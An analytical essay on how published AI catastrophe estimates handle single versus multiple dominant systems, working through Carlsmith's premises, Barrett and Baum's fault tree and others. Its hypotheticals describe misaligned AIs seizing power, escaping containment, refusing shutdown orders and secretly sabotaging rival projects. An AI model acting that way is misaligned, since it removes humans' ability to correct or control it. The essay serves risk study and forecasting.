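# How AI catastrophe probability estimates change when no single system has to dominate

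## What a singleton is and what catastrophe estimates measure

Researchers, forecasters and company executives have for some years estimated the chance that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or permanently harm it in some other way. In many of the arguments behind these estimates, one AI system pulls ahead of every rival and every government and then takes control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world under a single controller a singleton. But people could also lose control of the future to many AI systems with no leader, or to whoever holds a few resources that everybody needs. If someone comes to doubt that a singleton is necessary for catastrophe, whether they should change a published estimate depends on what event it was about and which futures it already included.

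### Singletons, and the lead that can produce one

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Besides a rogue AI, the definition covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than humans) that nobody could threaten or thwart. It also covers some cases with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to share the same values, Bostrom would count the cultures and their common values together as an agency. A singleton can contain many people and groups with different goals, as a liberal state does.

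Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, so the word does not imply a catastrophe. For him, its main attraction was that it could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The danger is that nothing outside a bad singleton can correct it. When a single state ruins itself, other states can overtake it or intervene, and its people can emigrate, but no independent states exist outside a singleton.

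A decisive strategic advantage, unlike a singleton, is a lead that some actor holds. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, quote the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under which an AI has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A supermarket has a similar advantage if it has enough money to undercut every other shop in town until they close, but it becomes the only shop only if it actually does this. The town could also end up with one shop because the shopkeepers agreed to merge, in which case nobody needed the advantage.

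Bostrom expected an AI with such a lead to use it, partly because the things that hold back a human organisation would hold back an AI less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that a singleton does not always develop, since a power with superintelligence may never get a lead that large. Writers also differ on how large the lead must be. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines it more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by the opponents. A forecaster who uses that definition should give such a lead a lower probability than one who takes it to mean "would probably win".

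An estimate can involve a "decisive strategic advantage" without requiring a singleton. Barrett and Baum describe a scenario in which "one or more" superintelligences gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. A group of AIs could hold that advantage over humans while no member held it over the others.

### Losing power with or without a singleton

A unipolar world has one dominant actor, and a multipolar world has several of comparable power. Neither condition has to last. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside factors keep every AI from gaining a decisive lead, but a shift in power relations or an accident could still let one gain it. In what he calls the ecosystem scenario, by contrast, AI performance reaches a limit before any system can gain such a lead. The result is a network of interdependent systems that people cannot shut down because too much of daily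 life relies on them. He compares this network to the internet and the power grid.

That kind of dependence makes a chokepoint possible. A chokepoint is a resource or system on which so much depends that controlling it gives power over everyone who needs it. The owner of the only bridge into a town does not run the schools or the police and cannot conquer anyone, but can make demands of everyone who has to cross until there is a second bridge. The power grid in Takahashi's comparison becomes a chokepoint once some person, firm or AI can withhold it. Until then, it is a necessity but not a chokepoint.

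Disempowerment means that nearly all humans permanently lose meaningful influence over the future, whether or not they survive. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes several things the word can cover: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which they leave people unable to find food and shelter, form social ties and build a decent life; and disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can happen without the others. For example, a company founder who retires on a good pension and gives up every vote has no say over the firm but still lives comfortably.

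Disempowerment as defined here is closest to Bales's disenfranchisement. However, Bales would not call humanity disenfranchised under a human dictator, because a human still decides, even though nearly all humans would have lost their influence. This difference matters a good deal for estimates, because two people can estimate the chance of "human disempowerment" without noticing that only one of them is counting cases where a small group uses AI to seize power for itself.

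*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the outcome for people who survive as losing their influence and permanently lacking any realistic means to restore it. Handing a government's tax office to an AI would not meet this definition if the government could take it back next year.

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and becomes a singleton, which causes humans to lose power. If no singleton emerged in that story, humans would keep their influence.

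But a singleton can also form after humans have lost control. Suppose that thousands of AI systems come to run the firms, ministries and armies, and that people can no longer correct them. A century later, the systems merge or one defeats the rest. In other futures, humans lose control and no singleton ever forms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that step-by-step improvement in AI poses a substantial risk of eventual human disempowerment, even without coordinated power-seeking. According to the paper, societies take account of people through feedback that depends on people's participation, and this feedback weakens as AI displaces them.

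A singleton is a requirement for the loss of power only if it causes that loss. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, so someone who agrees with him could expect one in nearly every catastrophic future and still have no reason to think that catastrophe requires one.

### The event behind the number

An AI catastrophe estimate is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes, as an insurer does with house fires. Someone who says 10% claims to be about as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

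The press calls such a number p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is making "a wild guess". The figures may also measure different things, because some people use doom to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

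Estimates tend to be about one of four events. Extinction is the plainest. For AI takeover, a usable definition comes from Ryan Greenblatt, the author of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*: misaligned AIs, meaning ones that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls, seize effectively all power, and do so other than through deals with humans that they largely honour. The definition puts no number on the AIs, so it does not need a singleton. Disempowerment has the meaning given above. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been worth. Applied to the same five futures, the four definitions give different answers:

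| Future | Extinction | AI takeover | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs seize power and everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AIs seize power and people live on under them | No | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| A small human group uses AI to rule permanently | No | No | Yes | Depends on how it rules |
| People hand over decisions bit by bit and can never take them back | No | No, if no AI seizes power | Yes | Depends on what the future is then like |
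| Terrorists release an AI-designed pathogen that kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Some writers narrow the last column further. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. On that reading the slow handover of decisions may drop out of an estimate even if it ends just as badly. (Decisive does not mean that one actor is responsible. A war among many AI systems could be over in a week.)

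In Barrett and Baum's model, a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage over humanity is a catastrophe only if it uses that advantage to do great harm. This differs from views that count disempowerment itself as the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum call their position contestable and say they do not advocate it. A probability from their model would still leave out every future in which humans lose control and fare tolerably well.

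Greenblatt's notes show how much an estimate can depend on which outcome it measures. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He also guesses that the takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average across the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

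Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth. AIs with all the power and no reason to spare humans would kill them as a by-product of expansion, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for material. He thinks sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He puts about 85% on the AIs having at least a small motive to do so, either because they care slightly or because someone else with power would give them something in return. He puts about 20% on a small motive being too weak, for instance because several AIs are racing each other and cannot coordinate. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. After allowing for larger motives, and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he arrives at 15% for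 extinction through industrial growth. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for the violence of the takeover itself, for a total of roughly 25%.

Someone who accepts these figures and thinks a takeover is 20% likely would answer 20% when asked about AI takeover and 5% when asked about extinction from AI takeover. A newspaper could report these two answers from one person as a fourfold disagreement between experts.

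The 25% estimate is uncertain. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and one commenter puts the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. If that figure replaced Greenblatt's 85%, most takeovers would end in extinction, and the probabilities of takeover and extinction would be much closer. Converting an estimate for one into an estimate for the other therefore requires a judgment about how likely takeover is to lead to extinction, and people disagree about that.

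### Multiplying the steps

Greenblatt's 25% is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The usual notation is P(extinction | takeover), with the vertical bar read as "given". The step from 20% to 5% used the product rule, which says that the probability of two things both happening is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first:

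P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

With three steps, the last number has to assume both of the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

An estimate by premise decomposition applies this rule to an argument. For example, it might start with a hundred equally likely futures. In 50 of them, somebody builds AI capable enough to threaten human control (50%). In 20 of those 50, the AI is misaligned (40%). In 10 of those 20, a single system gains control of the world and humans permanently lose their influence (50%). The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%. The last factor is the share of the 20 futures with misaligned AI, because multiplying by the share of all hundred would give a wrong answer.

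Barrett and Baum's model has the same structure. It is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how failures combine into an accident, and a catastrophe requires all six of its conditions to hold. The conditions are that superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone builds the AI that starts it, containment fails, humans fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them. The model includes no probabilities for these conditions. If each had an 80% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all six would be about 26%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's widely cited estimate also multiplies the conditional probabilities of its premises.

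Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the probability of only the path they describe. In ten of the hundred futures above, somebody builds misaligned AI but no single system takes control. The 10% estimate includes no catastrophes from those ten futures, but that does not show they are safe.

Suppose the person behind the 10% now decides that many AI systems together could also take power from humans, and gives this a 4% probability. If the old estimate treated those four futures in a hundred as safe, the total rises to 14%. But if the person had already counted loose coalitions of AIs as "a single system", four of the original ten futures move to the new category and the total stays at 10%. The person could also count the same futures twice. For example, the original ten might include four in which many systems gradually reduce human influence and one of them ends up in charge. Adding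 4% for the new route would then give 14%, even though only ten futures end badly.

Adding 4 points to a 10% estimate gives 14% whether those points are a real increase or were already counted in the 10%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which futures the original 10% included.

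## Checking whether an estimate assumes one dominant system

An estimate can assume one dominant system in the wording of a premise, in a definition elsewhere in the document, or in a probability the author chose with one system in mind. The wording of the premises is the easiest to check.

### Marking the premises

To check an estimate, a reader can test each premise against an imagined future in which ten AI systems of comparable power have taken control from humans and none leads the others. A premise requires one dominant system if it would be false in that future only because there is no leader. "A single system gains control of the world", from the invented 10% estimate, is such a premise. "One or more AI systems gain control of the world" allows one or many. "AI takes control of the world" is ambiguous, because its author could have meant either.

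An estimate of this type multiplies the probabilities of its premises, so if one premise requires a single dominant system, the whole estimate does too. If a premise is unclear about whether one system dominates, the ambiguity is usually harmless early in the argument. For example, whether companies will be able to build AI that beats people at military strategy has little to do with how many such systems end up in charge. The ambiguity matters much more at the step where humans lose power.

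A singular noun doesn't reliably show that an estimate assumes one dominant system. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write about extinction after "a misaligned TAI takes over", where TAI stands for transformative AI. But they define transformative AI as "a suite of AI algorithms" that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can, so "a misaligned TAI" could refer to many programs.

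Growiec and Prettner expect power to concentrate. Anyone with the hardware can copy software perfectly at no cost, so an AI with a small lead could extend it by running on more computers and improving itself, and one TAI might eventually dominate the others. But their argument that humans would lose power doesn't depend on this. They write in a footnote that a lasting balance of power between several TAIs would also be bad for human empowerment and access to resources. A reader who missed the footnote could wrongly classify the argument as requiring one dominant system, then add a separate route for several TAIs that the argument already covers.

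Growiec and Prettner note that people typically use p(doom) for the probability of human extinction this century. In their account, several competing AIs can take people's power and resources, but the footnote leaves unclear how likely those AIs would be to kill everyone.

Other arguments refer to AI systems in the plural throughout. In one argument from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, humans build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems are competent enough to gain the power they need, and AIs end up with most of the control over the future, without any one AI having to control the others.

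Even when an argument's premises refer to AI systems in the plural, a forecaster's estimate can depend on how many systems there are. Suppose a forecaster quantifies such an argument by asking how much of the world's thinking will serve AI goals that conflict with human ones. A million small systems would count as much as one large system, but the small ones might have different goals and obstruct each other. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for that reason is treating many systems as safer than one, and should revise it if they change their mind about how well AIs with different goals would cooperate.

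When a premise doesn't specify whether one system dominates, you can often find out whether the estimate assumes it by asking the forecaster how likely one system is to pull far ahead of all the others, and how likely AI is to take control if that happens. Suppose she gives 30% to "AI takes control of the world" and answers 50% and 60% to these questions. Futures with a dominant system then account for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, which is her whole estimate. That leaves no probability for a takeover in the other half of futures, so her estimate assumes a dominant system even though the wording of her premise doesn't require one.

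If she had instead started with 40%, the remaining 10 points would have come from futures with no clear leader. Those make up half of all the futures she considers, so her estimate would imply a 20% chance of AI taking control in them. If nobody can ask the author, a reader can calculate the total under both interpretations and report both.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

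- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans.

Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column applies the test with ten comparable systems.

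| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far | One dominant system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Does not say |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Does not say |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Does not say |
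| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in such ways, collectively causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Allows one or many |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | Allows one or many |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Does not say |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new probabilities for the separate premises.

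The words "collectively" in premise 4 and "in aggregate" in premise 5 are easy to miss. Two thousand systems that each cause a billion dollars of damage would meet the threshold in premise 4. Premise 5 would be true if one AI took over an army, another a banking system and a third the power stations of several countries, as long as nearly all humans were permanently disempowered as a result. None of the AIs would have to rule the world. The premises with no mark either way don't make the estimate assume one dominant system. Premises 1 to 3 are about which systems people can build and want to build, and premise 6 only evaluates the disempowerment in premise 5.

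Section 6.3 of the report confirms this interpretation. Carlsmith writes there that the key risk is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares humans to chimpanzees, which have lost power to people even though no single person or institution rules the world. In his view, humans would be in a tenuous position if nearly all of the most capable APS systems sought power in misaligned ways and drove most scientific and economic growth. This could happen whether or not one system had pulled ahead.

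Many discussions of AI risk involve a "take-off", a transition from somewhat advanced AI to much more capable and dangerous AI. Carlsmith separates several claims about this transition, including that it would be fast, that AI improving AI would drive it, and that it would leave one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else. He assumes none of these claims. He thinks each could make an important difference, but that serious risks can arise without them.

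Carlsmith's estimate doesn't change when we drop the requirement that one system dominate, because it never included that requirement. Someone who thought it covered only takeovers by a single system and added 3 points for takeovers by many would raise it from 5% to 8% and count those takeovers twice. The same applies to other people's estimates on these premises, such as those that a group of superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate forecasting) later gave, as long as they kept to his wording.

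Someone who decides that a world of many comparable systems is more likely than they thought could still have reason to change the probabilities. Carlsmith argues that more developers would increase the risk that at least one is careless, which would raise the probability of premise 4. He also points out that a power-seeking system might have to contend with other misaligned systems, which could lower the probability of premise 5, although these systems might also cooperate. For instance, raising premise 4 to 75% and lowering premise 5 to 35% would give a total of 5.2%, almost the same as before. Such revisions reflect new beliefs about how the world works and don't change the range of futures the estimate covers.

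Carlsmith's appendix gives a version with only three premises:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. It is much harder to build aligned APS systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is again about 5%, but "collectively" and "in aggregate" are gone, and only the plural "systems" suggests that many AIs could share the responsibility. When only a short summary of an estimate is at hand, it helps to find the longest version before classifying it.

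### What Carlsmith's total leaves out

Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could still happen if one of his premises were false. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Someone might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that did not look attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such scenarios, but calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled". None of his examples depends on how many systems take power, so the adjustment does not account for a multipolar world.

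The addition is also tiny compared with his uncertainty. When he used low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He worries that visions of the future this specific are generally wrong, and that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already find it concerning. He also recognises that long chains of premises can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when judging the later ones, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so extra premises push the total down.

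Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI systems empowering human actors in the wrong ways, or misalignment leading to catastrophe without any AI seeking power. It therefore leaves out the small group that uses AI to rule permanently, though that counts as disempowerment in the sense used here. It also leaves out at least some versions of the gradual loss of influence described earlier, which need no coordinated power-seeking by AI. Takeovers after his deadline, such as one in 2090, are excluded too.

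Carlsmith also considers futures in which humans share power with misaligned systems they cannot remove. He thinks this is especially easy to imagine in a multipolar world. Such a future would not satisfy premise 5, since humans would still have some power. But he considers it dire and doubts it would be stable, because the systems would have reasons to keep increasing their share.

Carlsmith's estimate already covers disempowerment by one or more AI systems, so it shouldn't rise just because no single system has to dominate. Someone who wants the total probability of disempowerment may still have good reason to go above his number, because it includes only power-seeking AI and only the period up to 2070.

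### Barrett and Baum's decisive strategic advantage

The scenario in Barrett and Baum's model has a condition that Carlsmith's premises lack. It goes through five steps:

1. Humans create a seed AI, meaning an AI that can repeatedly improve itself.
2. The seed AI improves itself, which leads to a succession of more intelligent AIs.
3. One or more superintelligences result.
4. They gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
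5. They use it to cause a major global catastrophe.

Ten superintelligences could go through all of these steps together without any of them ruling the others, so the scenario allows one system or many. But it requires a lead large enough for complete world domination.

None of the fault tree's six conditions mentions a decisive strategic advantage by name, but the condition that containment fails requires one. Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that restricts an AI so that no superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, so containment fails when some superintelligence gains one. Someone who checks the six conditions without looking up this definition would miss the requirement.

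The definition also matters for AIs that keep each other in check. One type of containment in the model is AI enforcement, in which one or more AIs prevent others from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The enforcers must be motivated and able to do this. If five AIs stop a sixth from dominating the world but together hold all power over humans, containment has failed on the "one or more" reading, because nobody has contained the five. A forecaster who expects a lot of enforcement in a world of several comparable AIs might miss this case and give "containment fails" a low probability.

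Barrett and Baum left the probabilities to others, and whoever supplies them can reintroduce the assumption that one system dominates. In the earlier example, giving each of the six conditions 80% produced a total of about 26%. A forecaster might agree with five of these numbers but give only 50% to "containment fails", because she is thinking only of a single AI that dominates everyone, including the other AIs. Her total would be about 16%. If she then counted groups of AIs too and moved to 80%, her total would rise by about 10 points, even though the model's wording had not changed. The increase would be real, because she had previously treated futures in which a group of AIs escapes containment as safe.

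Dropping the decisive strategic advantage would be a larger change than dropping the singleton. In Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, AI progress stops before any system gains a decisive lead, but people still cannot shut the network down. A forecaster could include this scenario in Barrett and Baum's model only by arguing that the network as a whole holds the advantage. Someone who controls a chokepoint might be able to make demands of everybody without being able to dominate the world by force. The model also leaves out any AI that becomes dangerous without first improving itself, because its scenario begins with a seed AI. Barrett and Baum accept that other scenarios could do great harm, but they chose the seed AI scenario because it had already attracted so much scholarly and popular attention.

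### Estimates built from ways to survive

Some estimates multiply the chances that various protections fail, and in these the singleton can hide in a different place. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then describe four ways in which humanity could survive because one of these premises is false:

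- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would do it.

Catastrophe happens only if technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight all fail. If each has a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. At 90% each, it falls to 0.01%, and at 10% each, it rises to about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues also work through cases where the chances differ. With 10% for technical plateau, 20% for cultural plateau, 50% for alignment and 40% for oversight, the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

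The paper presents these figures as the results of different possible opinions and does not settle on one. One of its calculations seems to be wrong. For someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, it reports a probability of catastrophe between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

In their discussion of technical plateau, Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI could threaten humanity through "supernumerosity" as well as superintelligence. They imagine millions of AIs, each about as capable as a human, controlling large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. Strategic competition between these AIs and humans could destroy humanity. The first premise therefore requires systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, but none of them has to be far ahead of the others.

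A list of survival stories that assumed catastrophe requires one dominant system would include a story in which humanity survives simply because no AI gets far ahead of the others. Cappelen and colleagues include a similar story, in which several misaligned AIs fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in stable conflict with each other. But having many AIs is not enough in this story, since the conflict must also be stable and keep humanity alive. Cappelen and colleagues classify the story as a limiting case of oversight and doubt that the situation would last. They argue that safety and danger would rise at different rates as AI improved, and that the dangerous periods would add up over a long enough time.

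Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, which makes this objection stronger than it would be over a few decades. A stand-off with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down each year would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a millennium. Someone who uses their method for an estimate that runs to 2070 should be more willing than they are to count a stand-off as survival.

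A forecaster using the method could still mistakenly assume that catastrophe requires one dominant AI. Suppose she gives each of the four stories 50%, and 20 of the 50 percentage points for oversight are there only because she thinks no AI will dominate the rest. If she decides that many AIs could destroy humanity without a leader, oversight falls to 30%. The first three stories all fail in 12.5% of futures, so her probability of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to 0.125 × 0.7 = 8.75%. She would have no reason to remove the 20 points if they came from a considered judgment that the AIs would hold each other in check.

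The definition of survival may matter more than any of this. Cappelen and colleagues say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose so much autonomy that they can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude what they call mere loss of control, where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. For example, they class a story in which AIs take over world government but otherwise let humans flourish as a case of alignment. That would still be disempowerment if people could never regain their influence. An estimate of disempowerment would therefore have to include some futures that Cappelen and colleagues class as survival, whether one AI governs or many do.

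### The estimates compared

The first row of the table is the invented estimate, included for contrast. None of the four published accounts requires a singleton for humans to lose power. Four accounts are too few to show that estimates in general don't require one, and a forecaster can still assume one when choosing probabilities.

| Estimate | What it requires | Where to find this | Could dropping the singleton change the number? |
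|---|---|---|---|
| Invented estimate of 10% | One system that controls the world | The premise "a single system gains control of the world" | Yes, if the author treated takeovers by several systems as safe |
| Carlsmith: about 5%, later over 10% | Misaligned power-seeking by one or many systems, by 2070 | "In aggregate" in premise 5, and the discussion of competition for power in section 6.3 | No |
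| Barrett and Baum: no probabilities of their own | A decisive strategic advantage over humanity, held by one or more superintelligences | The scenario's third and fourth steps, and the definition of containment | Not if the probabilities follow the model's wording, but dropping the advantage could |
| Cappelen and colleagues: examples from 0.01% to about 81% | The failure of all four survival stories, with one or many systems | The passage on millions of human-level AIs, and the stand-off story under oversight | Only if the forecaster counted the lack of a leader as survival in itself |
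| Growiec and Prettner: p(doom) after an AI takeover | A takeover, after which one AI may or may not come to dominate | The definition of transformative AI, and the footnote on a lasting balance of power | Not for disempowerment, but possibly for extinction |

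## Dividing catastrophe into routes that do not overlap

After establishing which futures an estimate includes, a forecaster can sort them by how humans lose power. The groups must form a partition, with every future in exactly one group, for their probabilities to add up to the total. If 12 futures in a hundred end badly and three groups contain 5, 4 and 3 of them, the groups add up to the total of 12%. Counting a future in two groups makes the sum too high, and leaving one out makes it too low.

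It is easy to leave out some routes or to count the same outcome twice. *Trajectories to 2036*, a diagram of possible AI futures, notes that its branch probabilities do not sum to 1 because some branches are missing, and that its "China strike" and "US strikes" branches overlap with the one for a major global conflict.

### The questions in order

One way to divide futures into groups that do not overlap is to ask yes-or-no questions about each future in a fixed order and assign it to the group for the first question answered yes. The futures being sorted are those in which nearly all humans permanently lose their influence and AI plays a part, including those in which everyone dies. All the questions are about the moment when humans lose power.

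| Question, in order | Route if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Did one AI system, not under human orders, have effective control over the whole world? | Single dominant system |
| Did two or more such systems take power from humans, whether they cooperated or competed? | Several systems |
| Did an AI, a person, a firm or a state gain power over everyone by controlling something they all needed, without controlling the world? | Chokepoint |
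| Did people use AI to seize power or to kill, or did a war between them end human influence? | Human misuse or war |
| Did human influence drain away without anyone seizing power? | Gradual loss |
| None of the above | Other |

A dictator who rules the world through obedient AI is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but this scenario belongs under human misuse or war because a person makes the decisions. The probability of catastrophe through any singleton, human or AI, must include such scenarios as well as those in which a single AI system dominates.

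A chokepoint leads to permanent disempowerment only if nobody can ever get around it. The owner of the only factories for advanced chips might therefore demand that nobody else build one. If it could enforce that demand permanently, humans could lose their influence to a company that governed no territory.

The fourth question covers wars that nobody wanted. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes a scenario in which automated systems miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence and cause an unintended escalation. Such a war would still be between human states.

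The last row covers accidents. In one scenario from AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, people use AI to develop hazardous technologies and then accidentally cause a disaster that nobody wanted. Nobody seizes power and the disaster isn't gradual, so without the last row a forecaster would have to force such cases into another row or leave them out. If the last row held a large share of the total, that would be a reason to add another question.

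Asking the questions in a different order would still give routes that do not overlap, but some futures would fall under a different route. For example, if three AIs took over by seizing the power grids of three continents, that future would count under "several systems". It would count under "chokepoints" if that question came first.

### Why familiar labels overlap

The usual labels for AI catastrophes describe different features of a scenario. "Singleton" refers to the number of decision-makers, "chokepoint" to the means of gaining power, "gradual" to the speed, and "misuse" to whose intentions were behind it. All four apply to a scenario in which a firm uses AI to slowly take control of the world's electricity supply, and the AI then turns on the firm and rules alone.

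The summary table in Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) treats a scenario as a combination of separate choices: how large an advantage the AI has, how capable it must be before it stops cooperating with humans, where its capability comes from, how it becomes autonomous, and whether there is one AI or several. Because the choices are separate, the number of AIs doesn't determine any of the others.

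One of Sotala's examples is hard to label. Google begins to follow the advice of a strategy AI, which nudges the company towards ever more questionable ways of gaining power and secretly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google is the dominant world power. Sotala describes the AI as "confined but effectively in control", though most people watching would call this a corporate power grab. The scenario belongs under "human misuse or war" if the managers could still reject the AI's advice, and under "single dominant system" if they no longer could.

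The speed of AI progress is an unreliable guide to the number of winners, so a forecaster can't assume that slow progress rules out a single winner. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, states explicitly that the routes to a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power could then find a way to make itself far more powerful. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even if AI improved gradually. He later wrote that his original argument contained a big mistake, so it is only weak evidence that such a win is likely.

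Broad labels also cause double counting. One AI Impacts scenario, in which malign AI agents control the future, includes fast and slow versions and different kinds of agents. In another, competition produces results nobody wants. A future in which malign AIs compete with each other and crowd out humans fits both, so adding the two scenarios' probabilities would count it twice.

### First irreversible step or final state

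A scenario can also pass through several routes one after another. Suppose that by 2041, five AI systems from different developers run most of the world's factories, banks and armies. That year they stop obeying orders to shut down, and people cannot regain control. The five share power until 2061, when one defeats the other four and rules the world alone.

One rule classifies a future by its first irreversible step, the earliest point after which humans had no realistic way to regain their influence, even if they had fully understood their situation. Under this rule, the story counts as a catastrophe involving several systems, because humans lost power in 2041, before any one system dominated. Another rule classifies a future by its final state, which makes the story a case of a single dominant system.

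The first rule also settles other mixed cases. Suppose an AI gains control of the supply of advanced chips in 2035 and uses it to take over the world in 2045. If people could have built other chip factories during those ten years, the irreversible step came in 2045 and the route is a single dominant system. If they couldn't, the irreversible step came in 2035 and the route is a chokepoint. Similarly, a war that leaves governments too weak to resist a later AI takeover counts as the route only if the war had already ended human influence for good.

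The choice of rule can greatly change a split. The table shows the same twelve bad futures, out of a hundred, sorted under both rules.

| Route | By first irreversible step | By final state |
|---|---|---|
| Single dominant system | 4 | 9 |
| Several systems | 4 | 1 |
| Chokepoint | 1 | 0 |
| Human misuse or war | 2 | 2 |
| Gradual loss | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

In five of the nine futures counted under a singleton in the right-hand column, humans had already lost power when the singleton formed, so preventing it would not have saved them. The column's figure of three quarters therefore overstates the share of the risk that depends on a singleton. The first irreversible step is the better rule for judging whether catastrophe requires one.

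Sorting by final state makes more sense for someone who wants to know what living in the future would be like. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* uses such criteria, including whether the population falls by more than 99.9% in the century after a takeover and whether ten or fewer companies control superintelligent AI. The final state is also easier to describe than the moment when recovery became impossible. However, the forecaster has to choose which date counts as final. In the story above, the answer is several systems if that date is 2050 and a single system if it is 2070.

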